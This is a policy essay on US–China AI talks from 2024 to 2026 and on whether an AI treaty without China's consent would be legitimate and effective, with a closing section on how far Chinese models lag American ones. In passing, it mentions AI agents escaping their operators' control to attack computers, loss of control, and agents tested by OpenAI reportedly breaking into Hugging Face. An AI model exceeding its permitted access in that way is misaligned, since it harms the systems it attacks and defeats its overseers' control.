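# China's participation in an AI treaty and the prospects of a US–China agreement

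## The US–China talks on AI and the kinds of agreement possible

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise between governments about how companies, armies and state bodies build or use advanced AI systems. Proposals range from a single sentence in a summit statement to a treaty that caps the training of new models. One question is whether an agreement without China could be legitimate (states would have good reason to respect it) and effective (it would reduce the risks it addresses). Another is whether a US–China agreement could be credible and last.

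Both governments regard the two countries as the leaders in AI. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called them "two leading AI powers" in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of "two AI superpowers", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. If only one government limited its developers, the other country's developers could carry on, so each government has a reason to refuse limits that the other has not accepted. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that regulating frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability) would require the two countries to cooperate. He also warned that China must not become the dominant AI power, according to ChinaTechNews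 in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

### From a shared statement to limits on training

The possible agreements can be roughly ranked by how much they would require of the governments that sign them. A shared statement would require the least. The leaders agree on a sentence, for instance that humans must keep control of some decision, and their governments publish it. No agency has to do anything new, and neither side has to reveal anything. The statement still has some use, because lower-level officials learn what they may discuss with their counterparts, and either government can later quote it back to the other.

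An incident channel is a line through which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident, such as an AI agent that has escaped its operators' control and is attacking computers abroad. Each government would have to name an office to answer the line, decide which events warrant a warning, and accept that it will sometimes have to tell its main rival about an embarrassing accident.

The United States and China could cooperate on testing by exchanging descriptions of how each examines advanced models before release, which would commit neither to anything. Adopting common testing practices would go much further, because both countries would run comparable tests and treat comparable results as a sign of danger. Neither country fully has the institutions this would require. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the two bureaucracies from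 mid-2026, describes an "expertise-authority gap" on both sides, in which the people who know how to test models are not the people with power. In the United States, the deepest expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers and has no authority over their release. According to the same analysis, China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

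Secrecy is a further difficulty. An executive order of June 2026 set US agencies to work on a benchmark for the cyberattack abilities of frontier models, and the benchmark is secret, since its thresholds could give away sensitive facts about American cyber operations. Officials can hardly share such a test with China. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be an easier place to start, because neither government wants those capabilities to reach third parties. There is some American experience to draw on: since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration and the US national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk in a Top Secret setting. (The same analysis also lists cybersecurity among the first subjects for the two governments, so its advice on where to begin is not entirely consistent.)

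A more demanding kind of agreement would set duties for developers. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments discuss what a developer must do before releasing a system, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "what the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"). Each government would have to impose rules on its own companies, and the US government is poorly placed to promise that, because the June order encourages developers to give it up to 30 days of access before release, but they may decline.

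The strongest kind of agreement would set binding limits on training. The parties might cap the computing power used to train a single model, or ban some kinds of system until developers can show that they control them. Each government would need an agreed definition of what the limit covers, knowledge of where the large stocks of chips are, legal power to stop its own companies, and a way to verify the other side's compliance. It would also need to know what happens after a breach. The AI passages in the two governments' texts of September 2026 contain nothing of this kind.

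Governments can pursue several kinds of agreement at once. Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years to produce channels between technical bodies, political oversight of those channels, and narrow confidence-building measures on risks that both sides already recognise. It does not expect a single arms-control treaty. Only in its most optimistic scenario would the measures cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it.

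### Treaties and political commitments

An agreement's legal form is separate from how much it contains. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an agreement with any title, including "memorandum" or "protocol", can be a treaty if the parties meant to bind themselves. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, and after a serious breach the other party may suspend its own duties or end the treaty.

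A political commitment is a public promise between governments that is not legally binding, but a government that breaks one loses trust and may face retaliation.

The two forms also differ in who has to agree at home. Under the US Constitution, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, although presidents often conclude binding "executive agreements" without that vote. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. Two leaders can quickly make a political commitment without consulting either body, and a successor can drop it just as quickly.

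How much the two governments promise does not determine the legal form of their agreement. They could sign a treaty that only sets up a hotline, or announce a cap on AI training in a press release. Larger commitments would probably need a more binding form, since a government that gives up part of its lead in AI will want more than its rival's word, but a legal duty without verification might not reassure it much either. Everything the United States and China had agreed on AI by early December 2026 was a political commitment or something looser.

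### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The talks go back to November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and affirmed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Anadolu Agency's *US, Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss risks of artificial intelligence* (2024) traces the first round, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, to that summit. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese.

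Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists officials in Yang's delegation from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the office that runs the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission. The two sides had different aims for the talks. A White House spokesperson had announced an exchange on how each government understands and addresses the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese delegation took part in that exchange but, by its own ministry's account, also argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and protested against US restrictions on Chinese AI. The ministry reported no agreement.

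Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It covers only the decision to fire, so both armed forces can still use AI to detect a missile launch, rank targets or advise the person who decides. It also includes no way to verify compliance.

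The Geneva channel did not continue after the Biden administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing. It says generalist diplomats and security officials ran the talks without the institutions that could test a model or give orders to a company, so the presidents' endorsement produced "a channel, not a process". That may be right, but a change of president could have ended a better-staffed channel too, and one case is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

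### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, mainly to keep non-state actors from obtaining the most capable models. Anthropic had recently withheld a model called Mythos from the public over a similar concern, that hackers could exploit it. Diplomats often use "protocol" for a kind of treaty, but nothing in TAG24's account suggests that Bessent meant one.

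On 19 May Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The Chinese government had therefore announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society noted some weeks later that the US government had issued no parallel statement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit has a headline about "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit. She concluded that the Americans promoted deals while the Chinese promoted a doctrine, and that the two governments meant different things by the "strategic stability" both claimed.

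Nobody had yet settled what the dialogue would cover. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP that it might be broader than in 2024 and include topics such as youth employment. He thought separate meetings on advanced chip exports might improve the atmosphere.

### Washington, September 2026

The first round of the new dialogue took place just before the next summit, as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman disclosed it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trade negotiators had taken over from the security officials and diplomats who ran the 2024 talks. This arrangement gives the AI talks a short path to both presidents. It also places them alongside talks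 on tariffs and chips, from which Sun had hoped to keep them separate, and in the hands of a Treasury Department with few AI staff.

During his state visit of 23 to 25 September, Xi held talks with Trump on 24 September. He told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against one another, that they could continue their AI dialogue, and that humans must keep control of AI. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026) reports both leaders' remarks.

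Each government then published its own text. ChinaTechNews printed the passages on AI from both, and they are nearly identical, apart from the name used for the technology and one preposition.

| | White House fact sheet, 25 September | Chinese State Council text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | risks and benefits related to SI | risks and benefits related to AI |
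| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and he has said that all US documents will use the new term (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House listed the term among the things on which the two presidents had agreed, but the Chinese government did not confirm this. A foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology develops (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Trump also wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term, which China had not explicitly confirmed either, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI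 Talks*.

For now the difference seems to be one of wording. Researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, and a dialogue about those alone would be narrow. But Trump applies the term to AI in general, and on that reading the two texts have the same scope. The wording would matter if lawyers had to define an "SI incident", because one side could then read the phrase narrowly and the other broadly. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would trigger the channel and what notices each side would give.

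The phrase "by November" also caused some confusion because, unlike "in November", it can mean either before the month begins or no later than its end. Sputnik's Chinese translation used the first meaning, while the Korea Times took the phrase as a reference to the presidents' expected meeting in Shenzhen that month. Reporters also disagreed about what counted as the first round. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as inaugural, although the Chinese commerce ministry had already announced a first round and both governments' texts refer to the "next" exchange. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October for the date of the first meeting and whether senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

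Bessent had said more about the substance of the talks. He said later rounds could deal with autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

### Shenzhen and the round due in November

On 10 November Bessent set out the American plan in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release, and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents that the presidents had already agreed to set up. These measures all belong to the lower half of the ladder, and exchanging practices on testing would not oblige either government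 to adopt them.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. Ng (2026) described warm gestures between the leaders but said the technology disputes remained unresolved. In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) took from the Xinhua news agency, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that the technology always remains under human control.

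Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported the remark. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the pledge.

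The scope of the pledge is unclear from Bessent's words. He first referred to "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of target. He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The last version covers very little, since few governments would let a machine launch a major operation anyway. All three versions are broader than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but they are also weaker, because a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

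Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. It does not mention armed forces, and Xi had said much the same in Washington two months earlier, so the Chinese account gives no sign of a new military promise. The presidents may have agreed on something that neither government wrote down, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific one. Either way, the pledge is a weaker political commitment than the one made in Lima, because its terms rest on one official's recollection on television. Trump said that both leaders want regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report that Mint cites, which is in tension with his rejection of global rules.

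The next round of the dialogue had not yet been held when the presidents parted. UDN reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultations, but were still discussing the agenda and participants. On 24 November Caixin still described it as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the round took place on the 27th, who took part, or whether it produced any result. Trump and Xi were to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

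## Whether an AI treaty needs China's consent to be legitimate

Several dozen governments could write an AI treaty without waiting for the United States and China to agree on one. Critics might call it illegitimate because China, which has about a sixth of the world's people and many of its leading AI developers, had not consented. That charge can mean two things, which Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, meaning that its officials are justified in making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. An AI treaty could therefore have the right to rule even if Beijing rejected it, or lack that right even if most governments accepted it.

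### The legal rule on non-parties

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that has not joined it, unless that state consents. The chapter "Article 34" in a scholarly commentary on the convention derives this rule from the sovereignty and independence of states. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its provisions as customary law, which is unwritten law based on what states do and accept as binding.

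Suppose the United States, the European Union and Japan signed a treaty that capped the computing power used to train a model. The cap would bind them once the treaty was in force, even without China's consent, but China would have no duty to follow it unless it also consented.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty to affect non-parties in some ways, but none would overcome a Chinese refusal. Under Article 35, a non-party takes on a duty only if it expressly accepts it in writing. Article 36 is looser because it concerns rights. If the members offered every government warnings of AI incidents, non-parties would be presumed to agree. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can also bind non-parties by becoming customary law, but that would be difficult here. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that for a treaty rule to become custom within a short time, states must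 follow it widely and almost uniformly, including the states whose interests it specially affects. A limit on training frontier models would specially affect China. Even if the limit became custom, a state that had objected persistently while it was forming could generally stay outside it. The UN Security Council can impose duties on all UN members, but China has a veto there.

Article 34 does not stop the treaty's members from putting pressure on China. They could keep its AI services out of their markets or refuse to sell it chips, though other law, chiefly trade law, would determine whether these measures were legal. They could not accuse China of breaking a treaty it never joined. Whether the pressure would be justified is a moral question, the kind that the theories of legitimacy are mostly about.

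### Participation, results and the right to rule

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the German political scientist Scharpf distinguished two ways of justifying a collective decision. "Input" legitimacy comes from participation, through which the decision expresses the preferences of the people it binds. "Output" legitimacy comes from results that serve those people's common interest and deal with problems they can't solve separately. Scharpf was writing about national democracies and the European Union. His terms fit treaties only loosely, since it is governments that consent to treaties and citizens may have little say.

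An AI treaty without China can have a good claim to legitimacy based on participation, because every member has agreed to it. Scharpf cites the Roman maxim that people who have consented to something cannot claim to be injured by it. China has not agreed, but the members do not expect it to obey. The treaty's claim based on results is weaker, because if Chinese developers carried on regardless, citizens of the member states could reasonably ask what their own countries' restraint had achieved.

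Bringing China in could increase participation but worsen results, because negotiators might weaken the treaty until Beijing would sign it. Scharpf warned that when preferences conflict, the search for consensus may prevent any effective solution. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, added that a good record on either participation or results does not fully make up for a deficit in the other. He also argued that a decision needs more justification the more it damages important interests. A treaty meant to keep Chinese developers permanently behind American ones would therefore need a much better defence than a duty to report accidents, which harms outsiders very little.

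Buchanan and Keohane proposed criteria for judging the legitimacy of bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Security Council. The right-hand column below applies those criteria to an AI treaty.

| Criterion | What it requires | An AI treaty without China |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Democracies that respect rights continue to consent | China's absence makes no difference |
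| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least disputed human rights | Depends on the terms |
| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative is much better | Doubtful if China would have joined a stronger treaty |
| Institutional integrity | Its conduct broadly matches its stated procedures and goals | Doubtful if the members present it as a global solution |
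| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can get information and contest the institution's goals and whom it answers to | Doubtful if tests and thresholds are secret |

Buchanan and Keohane treated moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity as factors that strengthen an institution's claim to legitimacy, not as strict conditions. The more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim.

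China's consent matters most for the criterion of comparative benefit. If Beijing would have accepted reasonable terms but the members never offered them, they passed over a feasible and better treaty, and their own has a weaker claim to respect. If Beijing turned down a serious offer, the better treaty was never available. A treaty's legitimacy may therefore depend partly on whether its members made China a serious offer before signing. The criterion of openness raises a problem that has little to do with China. A treaty body that relied on secret tests, like the US benchmark for cyberattack abilities, would struggle to show outsiders that it was doing its job.

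### Arguments that China's consent is necessary

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that a fair and credible mechanism must give countries with different interests and levels of development a substantive part in setting the agenda and negotiating the rules. To show how far governments are from this, it cites a survey of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five of the main declarations on AI safety. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman reports a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), the United Kingdom and the United States tend to dominate the discussion.

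These figures support wider participation in general, but they don't make China's consent a special requirement. A treaty without Nigeria or Bangladesh would have the same defect on a smaller scale, and China's signature would not bring in the hundred states that had joined no initiative.

Other authors emphasise China's position in the industry. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that rules may need to cover all countries, particularly those whose companies are at the frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a full draft treaty, describes the United States and China as the main actors whose participation is key to any AI agreement. These arguments are about whether a treaty would work. Chesterman also thinks effectiveness is perhaps the best reason for wide participation, by analogy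 with pandemics and terrorism. On this view, China's consent matters only to the extent that a treaty without it would fail, because a failing treaty can't justify the burdens it puts on its own members.

A different argument applies when a treaty's members declare what nobody anywhere may build, because they are then claiming authority over people who never gave it to them. Rules about which models are acceptable would affect not only China but also the many people elsewhere who use Chinese models. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (The Brussels Times, 2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero reported that American models' share of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had fallen from around 70% to nearer 30% in a year, as Chinese models filled the cheaper end of the market. OpenRouter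 is only one service, however, and traffic to low-priced models is weak evidence of who leads at the frontier.

A treaty's legitimacy may also depend on what other governments believe about it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a study of the international AI summits that began in 2023, defines legitimacy as the "broadly recognized fairness, representativeness, and authority" of a summit as a place for decisions. It warns that if the summits relied heavily on the network of government AI safety institutes, countries outside the network, such as China, might feel excluded, which could undermine the summits' legitimacy.

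The Chinese government encourages such doubts. Zhao (2026), in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, quotes Zhou Haibing, a senior planning official, on China's support for the UN as the main channel of AI governance. In DigiChina's *Forum* on a speech by Xi in July 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote that developing countries are wary of following rules made in institutions they didn't build, and that Xi is betting they will find a Shanghai-based alternative attractive. That alternative is WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation founded that month, which had 37 members according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Johanna Costigan, in the same forum, doubted that Beijing would put its promises of equality ahead of its own political preferences. Even so, a treaty without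 China would have to compete for recognition with WAICO, which China sponsors.

### Arguments that it is not

Scharpf recommended in 2003 that when European Union member states cannot all agree, groups of them should be able to adopt common rules that apply only within the group. The same reasoning works for AI. If twenty governments limit their own developers, it is hard to see why they would need China's consent. The argument weakens once the treaty includes measures against outsiders. A clause that denied chips to every non-party would affect China directly, and the members could no longer claim to have bound only themselves.

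Buchanan and Keohane object to any rule that makes an institution's legitimacy depend on the consent of every state, because it would give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They reject the defence that a veto protects weak states from strong ones, because weak states form the majority in multilateral institutions and generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside such institutions than within them. That defence hardly applies to China, which is not a weak state. A veto also rewards holding out, since a government whose signature is indispensable can keep demanding more in return for it.

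The United States could refuse to join an AI treaty just as easily as China could. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that more than 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Anyone who thinks an AI agreement without China is illegitimate because it lacks a leading power should think the same of the Paris statement.

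Buchanan and Keohane also object, more radically, that many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights, so these governments are illegitimate and cannot confer legitimacy by consenting. If that is true of the Chinese government, its signature would add nothing to a treaty's normative legitimacy.

I think this objection is weaker than it looks.

Counting only the consent of democracies would also discount Beijing's half of any US–China deal, along with the signatures of many other governments that an AI treaty might want. It also leaves out the Chinese people, whose interests count whatever one thinks of their government. Buchanan and Keohane themselves complain that democracies tend to disregard the interests of foreigners, and a treaty among democracies could disregard those of 1.4 billion Chinese people. In the sociological sense of legitimacy, Beijing's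 consent plainly counts, because nearly every other government accepts that it speaks for China.

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a little evidence of what Chinese citizens want. The study surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked them to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Support for regulation was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. But Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans showed no clear preference, while respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Across all seven countries, the preference for international rules was small, about a quarter the size of the 12-point gap between proposals that favoured safety and those that favoured innovation. The survey did not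 ask about a treaty that left out a major power, but its results suggest that neither Washington nor Beijing is resisting strong public demand for a treaty.

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, holds that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of their useful results, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. On this view, a treaty that made AI safer may have some legitimacy even without China.

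On balance, the case against requiring China's consent is stronger, at least for a treaty that binds only its members. The opposing arguments do support the weaker claim that China should have a fair chance to shape the treaty and join it. Other governments should not withhold that chance, though a government can lose it by refusing it.

### Bletchley, the Council of Europe and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

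British politicians argued about including China in 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited it to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak defended the invitation on practical grounds, saying that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

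China attended the Bletchley summit, and *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* counts it among the 28 participants that supported the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, to discuss testing models before release. China therefore helped endorse the general principles but took no part in the practical arrangements. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* treats being invited and being able to shape an agreement as separate parts of participation, and China's participation at Bletchley consisted more of being invited than of shaping what was agreed.

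There are reasonable arguments for such a split. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that as many countries as possible join a moratorium on advanced AI while a small, vetted group does the most advanced research in an international project. Chesterman points out that human rights norms grew in large part from commitments that many countries joined before the obligations became demanding. The Bletchley Declaration had wide participation but required almost nothing, so it can't show whether China would have accepted a demanding text.

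The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, negotiated a convention on AI without China. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined its members in the negotiations. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and was the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. Its parties undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence, and the parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

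This seems legitimate, since the parties restrain themselves and impose nothing on China. But a state that took no part in the negotiations can accede only by invitation, after the convention has entered into force, and the parties must agree to the invitation unanimously, so any one of them could keep China out. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warned in 2023 that clubs of aligned countries make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later. Such accession rules may not matter much in a convention on human rights, but in one on frontier models they would undercut any claim that China had a fair chance to join.

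The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a closer parallel to a limit on frontier AI, because it restricts a dangerous technology and treats states unequally. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 could keep their weapons. All other members gave up the right to acquire them, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. China had tested a bomb in 1964, so it qualified to keep its weapons, although it had not taken part in the negotiations. The government in Beijing, which did not yet hold China's seat at the UN, denounced the treaty as a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to preserve their monopoly. It joined only in March 1992, and France joined later that year.

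By then about 140 states had joined. Most of the world had accepted the NPT while two of the five recognised nuclear powers stayed outside, which is good evidence that a treaty can have sociological legitimacy without the consent of every leading power. The comparison is limited because the NPT's heaviest duties fell on states without nuclear weapons, and China could eventually join without giving up its own, whereas a treaty that limited frontier training would require a real sacrifice from China. An AI treaty could still follow the NPT in letting China join whenever it chose, with the same standing as the United States.

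### Whether a deal between two powers would be legitimate to everyone else

The same objections apply to a US–China deal, with the rest of the world as the outsiders. Article 34 protects other states as it protects China, so Washington and Beijing could not create duties for India or Germany, but their deal could still affect those countries. Scharpf illustrated this problem with the German central bank, whose interest rate decisions could put people out of work in France, where no voter had approved them. Similarly, if the American and Chinese governments decided which AI risks were tolerable, people elsewhere would bear the consequences.

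How much this matters depends on the deal. A channel for reporting incidents takes nothing from other countries, though it may leave them uninformed. The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence is far more ambitious. The United States and China would lead a coalition to ensure that neither they "nor anyone else" advanced towards superintelligence, and would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states with power or leverage over AI development might join the council later. The draft's authors prefer a small number of parties because this keeps the agreement responsive and flexible.

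Other states would still have to consent before the agreement bound them, but their consent might do little to make it legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane observe that a weak state's choice to join the WTO is hardly voluntary, because staying out is so costly. A country that had to choose between accepting US–Chinese rules and losing its supply of chips would be in the same position.

The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) describes "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The signatories want companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review, and governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also want the UN to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance, roughly like the International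 Atomic Energy Agency. Neither the US nor China signed. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore did, as did Kenya and Kazakhstan, which are both members of China's organisation, WAICO. Membership evidently does not stop a government from asking for more than China has offered.

A similar split appeared in February 2026 at a summit on military AI in Spain. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding pledge of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China declined, but so did 48 other countries, so it is difficult to describe the two as lone holdouts against a united world.

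Commentators outside the two countries have been blunter than governments. The Tribune's writer complained that Washington and Beijing had built "a private room for themselves", and that their channel would do nothing for verification, standards or inclusion. García Herrero wrote that the rest of the world, including Europe, was not part of the conversation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but that middle powers can preserve some freedom of action by working together.

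The argument that other countries can make an AI treaty without China's consent also applies to a US–China agreement. If twenty governments may limit their own developers without asking Beijing, the United States and China may limit theirs without asking New Delhi. A deal that made a catastrophe less likely would help people everywhere, and requiring everyone's approval first might mean no deal. But this argument covers only the limits the two governments place on their own developers. Once they start to decide what other countries may build or buy, they need those countries' agreement, just as a Western coalition would need China's agreement to restrict what China may build or buy.

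Two new UN bodies, which stem from the Global Digital Compact that governments adopted in 2024, could give other states some say. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and first convened in July 2026, according to Chesterman. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting where governments can discuss AI policy with each other and outside groups. After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face in July, the panel said the incident had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, The Tribune reports. This is the sort of outside scrutiny that Buchanan and Keohane had in mind, because experts who work for neither the US nor the Chinese government can contradict both.

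Neither body can approve, block or verify a US–China deal, and both governments have a reason to keep it that way. The United States voted against the panel's list of members in February 2026. China publicly supports the UN as the main channel, but it has negotiated an incident channel and a dialogue with Washington outside the UN. Beijing could reduce this tension by reporting on the bilateral talks to the Global Dialogue, which would demand little of China and give other governments a chance to object.

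The NPT is a fuller model. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons won changes, including a new article on disarmament negotiations. The General Assembly endorsed the revised text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Each state then decided for itself whether to join. India considered the treaty discriminatory and has never joined.

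## What a treaty can achieve if China stays outside

An AI treaty without China could be legitimate and still achieve very little. Chinese companies would remain free to develop the systems it restricts, so a dangerous system might still be built, somewhat later and in China. As China caught up, members would find restraint harder to justify, and some would probably ask for exemptions or leave.

The members would also struggle to keep Chinese models out. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can strip out the safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer can never withdraw the model, as the British government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an example that the research group published in October 2026. GLM-5.3,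 an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. A treaty among Western governments would not stop someone in London or Chicago from downloading such a model.

The damage from China's absence depends on how close its developers are to the frontier and how much computing power they have to go further.

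### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, meaning the number of months since an American (or closed) model first did about as well on the same tests. Epoch AI calculates the lag from an index that combines many tests of general ability. The US testing body CAISI and the UK's AISI run their own tests.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
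|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models from 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
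| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

Three of these rows compare open models with closed ones. That is a decent proxy for comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models in 2026 were mostly Chinese, but it leaves out closed Chinese models. UK AISI warns that its results apply only to cyberattack abilities. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap it measures has narrowed.

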